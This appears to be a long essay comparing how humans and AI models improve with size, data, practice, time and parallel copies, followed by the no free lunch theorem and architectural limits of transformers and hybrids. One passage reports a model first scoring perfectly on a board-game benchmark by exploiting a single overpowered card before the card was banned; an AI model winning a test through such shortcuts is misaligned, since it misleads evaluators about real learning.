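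Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. The next table shows how doubling would affect it. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D.

| Change | Training computation | Fall in loss | Rise in the typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the weights | 2 times | 0.018 | 1.8% |
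| Twice the tokens | 2 times | 0.029 | 2.9% |
| Twice both | 4 times | 0.046 | 4.7% |

Doubling both a second time would quadruple the computation again and reduce the loss by only 0.038. The formula also explains why Chinchilla did better than Gopher, an earlier Google DeepMind model with four times as many weights but only about a fifth as much data. Gopher's predicted loss is 1.99.

The constants are less certain than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data reconstructed from the original charts and got a floor (E) of 1.82 instead of 1.69, and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. E is a limit on how well anything can predict a certain body of text. Even a model that could prove a famous conjecture would not know which word a stranger was about to type, so E should not be read as a limit on what a model can do.

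Brains have no comparable formula, because loss can't be converted into IQ points or a chimpanzee's skill at opening boxes. Nobody can therefore say whether performance improves faster with size in brains or in AI models. The clear difference is in how large each can get. The skull, the birth canal and the food supply limit an individual brain, whereas a developer who wants a larger model needs money, chips and electricity.

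### The faster fall in 2026

The 2022 fit is now mainly of historical interest. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

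Loss is an average per token, so the effect of these small drops builds up over a passage. For 100 tokens of code, a drop of 0.022 makes the model about nine times more likely to predict the whole passage correctly, and a drop of 0.156 makes it about six million times more likely.

A scaling law with fixed constants predicts that each new model will gain less than the last unless developers increase their spending faster and faster. OpenAI's chart doesn't show whether the constants stayed fixed, because its horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka wants to see the same data plotted against training computation. If the new models used far more computation, OpenAI may just have moved further along the old curve; otherwise, its researchers found a better one.

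gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, argues for a fairly dull explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model of early 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied the saved-up improvements to computing power it already had. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve is partly a backlog being cleared and may not last. This fits the dates well, though gw offers it as the explanation to beat and does not claim to have proved it.

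There are doubts about the measurement too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and that the test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The post describes this as possible but unlikely.

The bigger limitation is that loss leaves out much of a model's ability. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although almost three years of rapid progress separated them. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026)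 makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and publishes the equivalent curve for Anthropic, which shows that loss has fallen over time there too.

Machines can therefore improve along at least two curves at once, and one kept rising while the other was nearly flat. Loss also predicts poorly which abilities will come next. Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

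Human performance has risen over time as well, but slowly. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) found an average rise of about 2.8 IQ points per decade between 1909 and 2013. Better schooling and nutrition are the usual explanations, and both have natural limits; for example, a child can spend only so many hours a day in school.

### How much language each side needs

With data the human advantage is obvious, since the largest models read at least 10,000 times as many words as a person meets by adulthood. The 2022 formula gives an idea of what would happen to a model with a child's supply. With 100 million tokens, the last term alone would be about 2.4, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 4.1. It would be as uncertain about each token as someone choosing among 58 equally likely options, compared with seven for Chinchilla. (This stretches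 the formula far below the amounts of text it was fitted to, so the exact number means little.)

Models can learn more from so little text than they do with ordinary training methods, however. In the BabyLM Challenge, entrants train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that the winners used a modified architecture and outscored some models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly cover grammar and the meaning of short passages. Many entrants gave their models simple sentences first and harder ones later, as parents seem to do with children, but this mostly didn't help.

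In the second round, a model that combined two ways of predicting missing words came first. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, also found that entries did better the more computation they used, so a developer can partly replace data with computation. No entry in the track for images and text beat the organisers' baseline, so adding pictures didn't help. This is some evidence against the idea that children learn faster than LLMs simply because they can see what people are talking about.

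In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) went further in substituting computation for data, using only 200 million tokens and setting no limit on computation. A large model trained repeatedly on so little text tends to memorise it, so they penalised large weights about 30 times more heavily than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Together, these methods matched the performance that the standard recipe would reach with about five times as much data. If the same saving held for the largest models, which nobody has shown, the data gap with people would shrink from a factor of at least 10,000 to at least 2,000.

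If evolution prepared people to learn quickly, as Griffiths suggests, such comparisons may be unfair to AI models, because pretraining has to supply what people get from both evolution and childhood. It is fairer to compare an adult and a trained model learning the same new game, and there the human lead has shrunk or disappeared. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people. Astra wrote itself notes in a compact code it had made up, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves it still had to make.

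People therefore perform much better than machines when both have only a small amount of text to learn from. Machines can eventually reach a higher level of performance, because they keep improving even after reading more than a thousand people could in their lifetimes. How their rates of improvement compare depends on whether the machine starts untrained or with years of training behind it.

### Practice at one board game

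Practice usually helps people a lot at first and then less and less. *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice* (Newell and Rosenbloom, 1981) described this with a power law, in which each doubling of practice cuts the time a task takes by the same percentage. If the cut is 20%, a task that takes 100 seconds on the first attempt takes 80 on the second, 64 on the fourth and about 51 on the eighth. *The power law repealed* (Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort, 2000) showed that the smooth power law comes partly from averaging many learners, and that individuals' curves tend to flatten sooner.

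As recently as July 2026, it was doubtful whether AI systems improve with practice at all. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play the opening of Earthborne Rangers. Players explore a wilderness and try to complete up to 21 objectives. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models probably hadn't memorised it, and because it is mostly text, so trouble interpreting images would not explain a low score. The models could take notes between games, and they knew that only their last games would count.

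The models' scores stayed flat over as many as 30 games. An experienced person had scored 20. Epoch AI guessed that new players would score between 0 and 8, mostly towards the lower end, so the models probably started out better than many beginners but did not improve with practice.

Two habits held GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 back. First, they rushed at objectives without dealing with threats, which built up fatigue. Fatigue uses up a player's cards, and the day ends when none are left. The models took 2.1 points of fatigue per round and got fewer than eight rounds a day. An expert takes about 0.6 points and gets about 15 rounds, while random play takes 3.5 points and gets about five. Second, the models kept choosing the same kinds of deck, although the best deck might be worth twice as much as the worst and they could have used most of their games to experiment. When Epoch AI gave them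 an expert's written advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

To measure human performance, Epoch AI then recruited 15 participants, two of whom dropped out early, to learn the same version of the game through a similar text interface. It gave them ten games and paid them $30 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores. The best participant completed all 21 objectives.

By autumn the models' results had changed. Leading models since GPT-6 Astra have averaged above the median person and sometimes equal the best one, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page of one researcher's reports, records that Astra at first got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. The top human player had used the card too. Epoch AI then banned it because the benchmark was meant to test learning in general,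 and one clever trick is weak evidence of that. Astra's published score comes from games without the card.

A model could still score high because it played well from the start, rather than because it learned. To isolate learning, Epoch AI compares a model's best score after ten games with its best score when it gets only two and has to do well immediately. Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten games than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. In July, this difference was either negative or indistinguishable from zero.

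Epoch AI could not reset people's memories, so it measured their learning by comparing their first two games with their last two. That may exaggerate human learning a little, because people knew that their first games didn't count, although the transcripts show them trying hard from the start. Epoch AI's page gives no average for the human gains, so it is hard to tell whether people or models improve faster. Models may stop improving sooner. Extending the run from 10 games to 18 had little effect on the models Epoch AI tested before it dropped the longer runs in September, whereas people can need dozens of games to master Earthborne Rangers. The newest models might do better with more games.

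How much a model gains from practice also depends on what the software lets it keep. When the ARC-AGI-3 software discarded GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves, the model scored lower. It also cost more to run, about $26,000 instead of $19,000 according to the software developer Simon Willison, probably because it had to redo that reasoning.

### Two hours or thirty-two

In 2024, AI agents were better than human experts at short research tasks and worse at long ones. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a METR study, set seven problems in machine-learning engineering, such as speeding up a program for a graphics chip or repairing a damaged language model. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. An attempt scored 0 if it did not improve on the supplied code and 1 if it matched the organisers' own solution.

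| Total time | Who did better |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agents, with about four times the experts' score |
| 8 hours | The experts, narrowly |
| 32 hours | The experts, with about twice the best agents' score |

The agents scored higher at first, but the experts improved faster with more time. The experts spent the first hours reading code that an agent could read in minutes, then kept finding improvements after the agents had stopped finding them. Nobody worked for 32 hours, though. The 32-hour figures are the best result from several shorter attempts, so the last row partly reflects how much each side gained from trying again.

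By November 2026, METR's tests no longer showed this crossover on coding and optimisation tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on these tasks. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. People may still do better than models over several weeks, but testing this would be very expensive.

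A model's 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long they take the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they can write a program in one go and have less to look up. The human times are also for people new to the project. A two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, but someone who already knew the code might need much less.

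The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, in which each task's length was based only on the people who finished it. Including the people who failed makes the tasks look longer and raises the models' horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

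More time may help AI systems less on tasks where success is harder to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests from the same METR study. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's experience with its own work suggests the same pattern. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, although the company's models can do checkable tasks several times as long.

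Researchers can measure judgement about which experiments to run, and AI systems do very well at it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill could not decide the outcome. The test limited the computation used for experiments rather than the time spent. Opus 5.5 used that computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, so it would need about 43 hours of chip time to get as far as an expert who needed 100.

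The results of TasteVal and METR's tests of judgement seem to conflict, but the tests give different feedback. A researcher who runs an experiment gets a number back and learns the same day if they were wrong, while someone who designs a useless evaluation gets no comparable feedback. So the human advantage on long tasks probably came from the lack of a reliable signal of progress, which is more common in long tasks, rather than from length itself. People still seem able to reach a higher level of performance than AI systems when that signal is missing.

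AI systems do benefit from extremely long runs when a program can check the result. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Mantell and Stewart mention, models have to rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long, and are allowed to work alone for weeks. The best score in July 2026 was 56%.

### More people or more copies

Adding people to a project helps less and less because they have to coordinate. A team of 5 has 10 pairs of members who may need to talk, while a team of 50 has 1,225. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2016) studied 58 open-source software projects with more than 30,000 contributors in total and found that output per person fell as teams grew.

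The simplest way to use many copies of a model is to have each one try the same problem alone and have a program keep any answer that works. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that one open model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs in a single attempt, and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. People could also work this way, but few companies would pay 250 programmers to fix the same bug separately.

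The gain depends on how much the attempts vary. METR reports that on tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. The next table compares this pattern with one in which every attempt at every task has an independent 50% chance of success. It assumes that attempts at the tasks with mixed results also have a 50% chance.

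| Attempts at each task | All tasks are even chances | METR's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 65% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 67% |

Both agents look identical on one attempt, but after the first few copies, adding more barely helps the second. "Always failed" refers only to the handful of attempts METR made, so a thousand more might solve a few of the remaining tasks. Ten people would probably do better than ten copies, since each person has had a different education and gets stuck in different places. Copying weights exactly helps machines a great deal with sharing knowledge, but it also gives every copy the same blind spots.

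Making more attempts also helps only if a person or program can recognise the right answer. Brown and colleagues found that when no program could check the results, the usual ways of choosing among them, such as taking the most common answer, gave no further improvement after about 100 attempts. A correct answer may well have been among the attempts, but these methods failed to pick it out.

Copies can also divide a job between them, which works only if the job comes apart. As METR points out, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could finish them in an hour. Debugging a complicated system is different, since each repair reveals the next fault. If a share s of a job has to happen in order, n workers can speed it up by at most

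1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

If 10% of a job can't be split among workers, ten workers can do the job at most 5.3 times as fast as one, and 10,000 can do it not quite 10 times as fast. This limit depends on the job, so it is the same for people and machines.

Kim, Gu and colleagues found something similar in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which compared single agents with several kinds of team. A team with a coordinator did 81% better than one agent on financial analysis, where members could work on separate parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39–70% worse than a single agent. The team members used their limited computing budget to communicate with one another, leaving less for the task.

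The most famous use of copies is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. Together they worked 880,000 hours, which is about a century of nonstop work for one agent. But if just 1% of the work had to happen in order, the formula limits the speed-up to 99 times, and one agent could have finished in about a year.

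Nobody can tell how much the number of agents contributed without a run of the same model with one agent or a hundred. It is also unclear how much the agents had to discover themselves. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof for the case with no outside force, with heavy help from AI, which suggests that two people using AI can make similar progress.

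Assembling a team of 10,000 mathematicians would take years, and most of them would need months to learn the problem. A copy of an AI system starts with everything the original knows and costs far less to add than a person. But on work that has to be done in order, adding copies can't raise performance any further than adding people can. The limit may be lower for copies when a problem needs someone who thinks differently.

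## What theorems about trade-offs prove

More data, time or copies cannot help a machine do something mathematically impossible. Researchers have proved several limits on what learning systems can do, and Hoel, like Goldfeder and colleagues, cites one of them to argue that no mind can be truly general. But a limit keeps machines from surpassing people only if it lies below what people can do.

### The no free lunch theorem

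The best-known of these results began with search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered programs that look for the best of many options. A problem gives every option a value, and a program learns that value only by trying the option. It can use what it has found so far to decide what to try next, and it never tries the same option twice. For any two such programs, a₁ and a₂, Wolpert and Macready proved that

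Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where f is a problem, m is the number of options the program tries, d is a list of the values it finds, and the sum runs over all possible problems. Every program therefore finds any given list of values equally often. However someone scores those lists, all programs come out equal on average.

If three closed boxes each hold a 0 or a 1, there are eight possible problems. Whichever box a program opens first, it finds a 1 in four of the eight. If it finds a 0, the next box it opens holds a 1 in two of the remaining four. Every program, even one designed to avoid 1s, therefore finds a 1 within two tries in six of the eight problems.

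Wolpert had published a counterpart for learning in 1996. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that every learner is correct on 50% of the yes/no cases it has not seen, averaged over all possible problems. For example, suppose a learner finds out whether the first two of three mushrooms are edible and has to guess about the third. The next table shows all eight possibilities and how three simple learners do on each.

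| Mushroom 1 | Mushroom 2 | Mushroom 3 | Repeat the last label | Reverse the last label | Always guess yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | No | Yes | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Yes | No | No | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong | Right |
| No | Yes | No | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| No | No | Yes | Wrong | Right | Right |
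| No | No | No | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight rows, and a more sophisticated one would do no better. The rows form four pairs, and the two rows in each pair match on the first two mushrooms but differ on the third. A learner has the same information in both rows of a pair, so it makes the same guess in both and is right in exactly one.

The same counting works for bigger problems. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that with n inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, k^(n−m) labelings still fit the evidence. For any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these labelings assign each possible label, so the evidence favours no label over another.

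The theorem proves one version of the claim that no machine can be better than people at everything. A machine that did at least as well as a person on every possible labeling, and better on some, would have a higher average, which the theorem rules out. The same reasoning applies to any two predictors, so a person cannot outperform a lizard or a coin flip in this sense either.

### Why the theorem does not bind in an orderly world

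The theorem's average gives equal weight to every possible problem, including those with no pattern. Suppose instead that mushrooms growing together are usually alike, so that "all edible" and "none edible" each have a probability of 35% and the other six rows have 5% each. The learner that repeats the last label is then right 80% of the time, the one that reverses it 20%, and the one that always guesses yes 50%.

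Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that an uneven world is not enough by itself. A learner does well only when its assumptions match the problems it meets. If neighbouring mushrooms usually differed, the learner that reverses the last label would do best. Wolpert also describes a scientist who tests several methods and then uses whichever did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, this scientist does as well as one who uses whichever did best. Scientists don't work this way because they assume that a method that has passed its tests will probably go on working, but logic alone cannot justify that assumption.

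Goldblum and colleagues argue that the most important regularity is simplicity. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. A very short program can produce a million alternating 0s and 1s, but a million coin tosses almost certainly need a program about as long as a list of the results, because the chance that any program shortens random data by 21 bits is less than one in 500,000. Almost all the problems that the theorem averages over are therefore ones on which nobody could learn anything.

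Real data have patterns that random data lack. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several real datasets to well below their original size, which would be practically impossible with random labels. Networks also seem to be biased toward simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed for. Image-recognition networks did well on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays after the researchers turned the tables into pictures. GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to number sequences with simple formulas, and even untrained language models produced simple sequences more often than chance would.

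This shared preference would explain why one kind of learner can succeed in many fields. It can also weaken an apparent trade-off. Goldblum and colleagues combined a small image network that was better on small datasets with a larger one that was better on a large dataset. They built in a preference for the small network, and the combination did well on both kinds of dataset.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that learners need such a preference, but ask where it could come from. Past success cannot justify it, because learning which assumptions work is itself a learning problem, and the theorem applies to that too. They imagine creatures born with a fixed answer to every possible question, each of which has 19 possible answers. The creatures face a new question every day, and those that answer wrongly die. If the first generation contains every possible set of answers in equal numbers, the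 survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Evolution can improve on chance only if some sets of answers are more common to begin with, as they would be if simple biological machinery arises more often than complicated machinery.

Their own proposal is to prefer programs that are short given all the information already available. The ideal version, Solomonoff induction, considers every program that fits the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No computer can run it, but they prove that another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. This is close to the opposite of the lesson usually drawn from the no free lunch theorem. An ideal generalist would never do much worse than a specialist that started with no extra information, although a specialist with a lot of background knowledge could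 do much better.

Wolpert objects that people who argue from simplicity merely assume that simple problems are more likely. That is correct, but human learning also relies on an assumption of this kind. Machines exist in the same universe as people, so they can also use whatever regularities let people learn.

### When the theorem does hold

Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* shows that all search programs perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the options in any of the problems always produces another problem in the set. With three boxes, only 15 of the 255 possible sets of problems meet this condition, and with four boxes only 31 of 65,535 do. Sets of practical problems are unlikely to meet it, because practical problems tend to have patterns that shuffling would destroy. For example, the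 height of a real hillside changes gradually, and it would no longer do so if the locations were shuffled.

Even when the condition holds, a machine can beat a person by working faster. Wolpert and Macready count how many options a program tries, not how long it takes. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 boxes. This set of problems meets the condition, so no order of opening the boxes is better than any other. But a faster machine might open 900 boxes in the time a person takes to open 10, which would give the machine a 90% chance of finding the prize and the person a 1% chance.

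The theorem therefore allows AI to be far more capable than people. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* gives an example that would not violate it: an AI equivalent to a whole world of researchers who think 1,000 times faster and can copy themselves at will. Hoel's reader made a similar point about people and lizards. Hoel replied in the comments at The Intrinsic Perspective that intelligence can have slopes and valleys without having a highest peak, and that a machine can be superhuman without being an all-powerful superintelligence. Both points may well be right, but neither rules out a machine that outperforms people on every task people care about.

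### Limits that depend on the design

Trade-offs arise because a system has limited memory or time, so they differ from limits on induction. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list dozens of impossibility theorems and class the no free lunch theorems as limits on induction, separately from trade-offs. In the mushroom example, induction fails because the learner lacks information, so more memory would not help.

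A theorem about every finite physical system also applies to the human brain, so it cannot show that machines are more limited than people. This might be possible with a theorem about one AI architecture, because brains have a different architecture. But engineers could get around such a limit by changing the architecture or adding something to it, so assessing the theorem's importance also requires checking how many resources the workaround would take.

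### Fixed memory and exact copying

A language model has to keep track of the text it has read so far, and transformers do this with attention. For every token, the model stores a key, which helps to find the token again, and a value, which holds its content. To produce the next token, it compares the current position with all the stored keys and reads mostly from the best matches. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains that the stored data grow in proportion to the length of the text, while the total computation grows with its square, so a text twice as long needs four times as much computation.

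A recurrent network instead keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it after each token. Each new token then costs the same amount of memory and computation, however long the text is. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved what this saving costs. Suppose the summary has 10 bits, so it can be in 1,024 different states, and the network has to repeat a random string of 12 bits, of which there are 4,096. The network answers from its summary alone, so it can give at most 1,024 different answers and must get at least three-quarters of the strings wrong. In general, a network with S states can correctly copy at most a share

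S / D^L

of the strings of L symbols from an alphabet of D symbols. This result is unconditional. It depends only on counting and holds however many weights the network has.

A transformer with two layers can copy far longer strings. It finds where the last few symbols occurred before and outputs what came next. This works as long as no sequence of that length occurs twice in the string. The number of weights it needs grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. Its stored data grow in proportion to the length, but that is close to the minimum for any system that has to remember the whole string.

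A summary of just 1,000 ordinary computer numbers can hold about 2,000 tokens, so the proof alone does not show that real systems perform worse. Jelassi and colleagues therefore trained networks to copy strings of random letters. Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent network. The accuracy of recurrent networks trained on strings of up to 50 letters fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings were longer than that. Recurrent models trained on ordinary text were also worse than transformers of similar size at looking up a number in a phone book, even though they were better at predicting text.

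These results don't show that machines are inferior to people, because a brain's memory is finite too. Most people can repeat only about seven random digits after hearing them once. To copy a long document, people keep looking back at the page, which is roughly what attention does. A recurrent network could also copy a document piece by piece if its software let it reread the text.

Many recent models are hybrids, often with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that each unit of such a recurrent layer can hold about 128 associations. The unit stores each association along a direction in a 128-dimensional space, where at most 128 directions can be at right angles to one another. A 129th association must therefore overlap with earlier ones, and it partly overwrites them. The attention layers are there to find exact details that the recurrent layers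 have lost.

*ZGCM-1* (2026) compares three models of about 7.4 billion weights reading a text of 256,000 tokens. One of them uses sliding windows, in which most attention layers store only the last 128 tokens:

| Design | Layers that store the whole text | Memory for the text |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in every layer | 32 of 32 | 32.0 gigabytes |
| Hybrid with recurrent layers | 7 of 28 | 7.0 gigabytes |
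| Hybrid with sliding windows | 5 of 32 | 5.0 gigabytes |

Hybrids also have less data to move when one computer processes a prompt and another generates the answer. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that, for prompts of 32,000 tokens, one hybrid produced this data at a thirteenth of the rate, and another at a quarter of the rate, of comparable models with attention in every layer.

These designs reduce, but do not eliminate, the memory and time that attention requires. According to *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026), the attention layers' memory in the small hybrid Qwen3.5-4B is as large as the recurrent layers' after about 768 tokens and more than 300 times larger at 256,000 tokens. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) found that the remaining attention layers still take most of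 the time per token when the text is long. The proportion of these layers varies by model, with 16 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B and 18 of 36 in gpt-oss-120b.

### Few layers and many steps

Attention's second weakness comes from working in parallel. During training, a transformer processes all the tokens of a text at once, which makes it fast to train on huge amounts of data. But each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the model can carry out in sequence before producing an answer.

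In the shell game, for example, someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps pairs of cups many times. A player can follow the swaps one by one, but a network has a fixed number of layers and would soon run out if it handled one swap per layer. It could save layers by combining each pair of consecutive swaps into one rearrangement, then combining those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. This would take 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 rounds for a million. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the game, so with this method a long enough game would need more layers than the network has.

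*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the formal version. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems solvable by circuits of reasonable size with a fixed number of layers and parts that can check whether most of their inputs are on. The shell game is one of the hardest problems in another class, NC1, which allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If the two classes differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow shell games of every length when it answers immediately.

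Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 are different, but nobody has proved it, and the proofs of 2026 do not appear to have changed that. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* (Nag, 2026) proves a new limit on voting circuits with two layers, but separating the classes would require a limit for every fixed number of layers. AI systems also proved new results that year about the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers. The one that most excited Aaronson in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* concerns circuits that add and multiply, and it does not settle whether TC0 equals NC1. The limit on step-by-step problems therefore still depends on a conjecture, although the limit on copying has been proved.

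The conjecture also leaves open how soon a real transformer would fail. A few dozen layers might in principle be enough for an enormous number of swaps, but Merrill and colleagues found that a trained transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew, while a recurrent network and a hybrid stayed nearly perfect. The transformer evidently did not learn the efficient method, if it could have implemented one.

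A transformer can get past this limit by writing out its reasoning. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so it can write down where the ball is after each swap and handle one swap at a time. Merrill and colleagues mention proofs that transformers reasoning in this way can run any computer program, although Goldblum and colleagues point out that this would need an unlimited context window. Extra tokens get a transformer past the limit only if they carry results forward. Blank filler tokens give it more parallel computation but leave it confined to TC0.

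Writing out intermediate steps gets around the limit, but it takes time and memory. A game of 1,000 swaps takes about 1,000 written steps, and each one adds to the text that the attention layers have to store. People also need time and memory to follow the swaps, and often need paper. A model that has to answer at once may do worse than a person who gets a minute to think. If both can take as many steps as they need, the theorem doesn't imply any advantage for people.

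### What a hybrid can do that its parts cannot

Some recurrent layers can also get around this limit by updating a record of the cups after every swap. Early designs such as Mamba cannot, because they are confined to TC0, like transformers. Merrill and colleagues made one small change to a newer kind of layer. If the original layer has stored the numbers 6 and 2, the strongest update it allows on the difference between them replaces both with their average, 4, which erases the record of which was which. The changed layer can swap them. Several well-known hybrids, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, do not have this change, so the proof about hybrids does not automatically apply to them.

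The proof uses a task that requires both skills. A program has a long list of 0s and 1s and five variables that each point to a place on the list. It swaps the variables many times, then looks up the entry that the first one points to. A recurrent network fails when the list is too long for its memory. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer that answers at once fails when there are too many swaps. A hybrid can do the task at any length by tracking the swaps with one kind of layer and looking up the entry with the other. It differs from Kelly's Swiss army knife because it can do a task that neither network can do alone.

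Merrill and colleagues also built a hybrid with 7 billion weights, Olmo Hybrid, and trained it on up to 6 trillion tokens. They compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of almost the same size. The hybrid reached the same accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge with 49% fewer training tokens, and the same loss on web text with 35% fewer. On a test of finding information in texts of 64,000 tokens, it scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Part of that gain came from a new way of handling token order, because the hybrid scored 76.9 when it used Olmo 3's method.

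The comparison favors the hybrid slightly more than it appears to, because three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers use sliding windows. A transformer with full attention in every layer might do better on long texts, but it would need much more computing power. The hybrid also didn't beat Olmo 3 on everything, scoring 92.2 on texts of 4,000 tokens, where Olmo 3 scored 95.8. After it had finished training on ordinary and long texts, the hybrid was ahead in all five groups of standard tests but slightly behind on two of four tests that the developers had held out. Those two gaps were under one point and could be chance. Trade-offs evidently remain between these designs, but they are small compared with the overall gain.

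### Shared circuits and doing two things at once

Networks learn faster when several tasks share an internal representation. Suppose that recognising words takes 10,000 weights and each task that uses words takes another 1,000. Ten separate networks would need to learn 110,000 weights, but one network with a shared part would need to learn only 20,000, and training on any of the ten tasks would improve the shared part.

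Sharing causes problems when the network has to do two of those tasks at once. If the shared part has 1,024 possible states, it can represent any one of 1,024 words. Two unrelated words have more than a million possible combinations, so the tasks must take turns or the shared part needs twice as many bits. Like the proof about copying, this argument holds unconditionally, but it matters only if the shared part has no spare capacity. How much a network shares depends on its training. This problem arises while a network is working, whereas the negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues describe arises while it is learning.

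People have the same difficulty. Most can walk and talk at once, but few can read a letter while following a conversation, because reading and listening both depend on understanding language.

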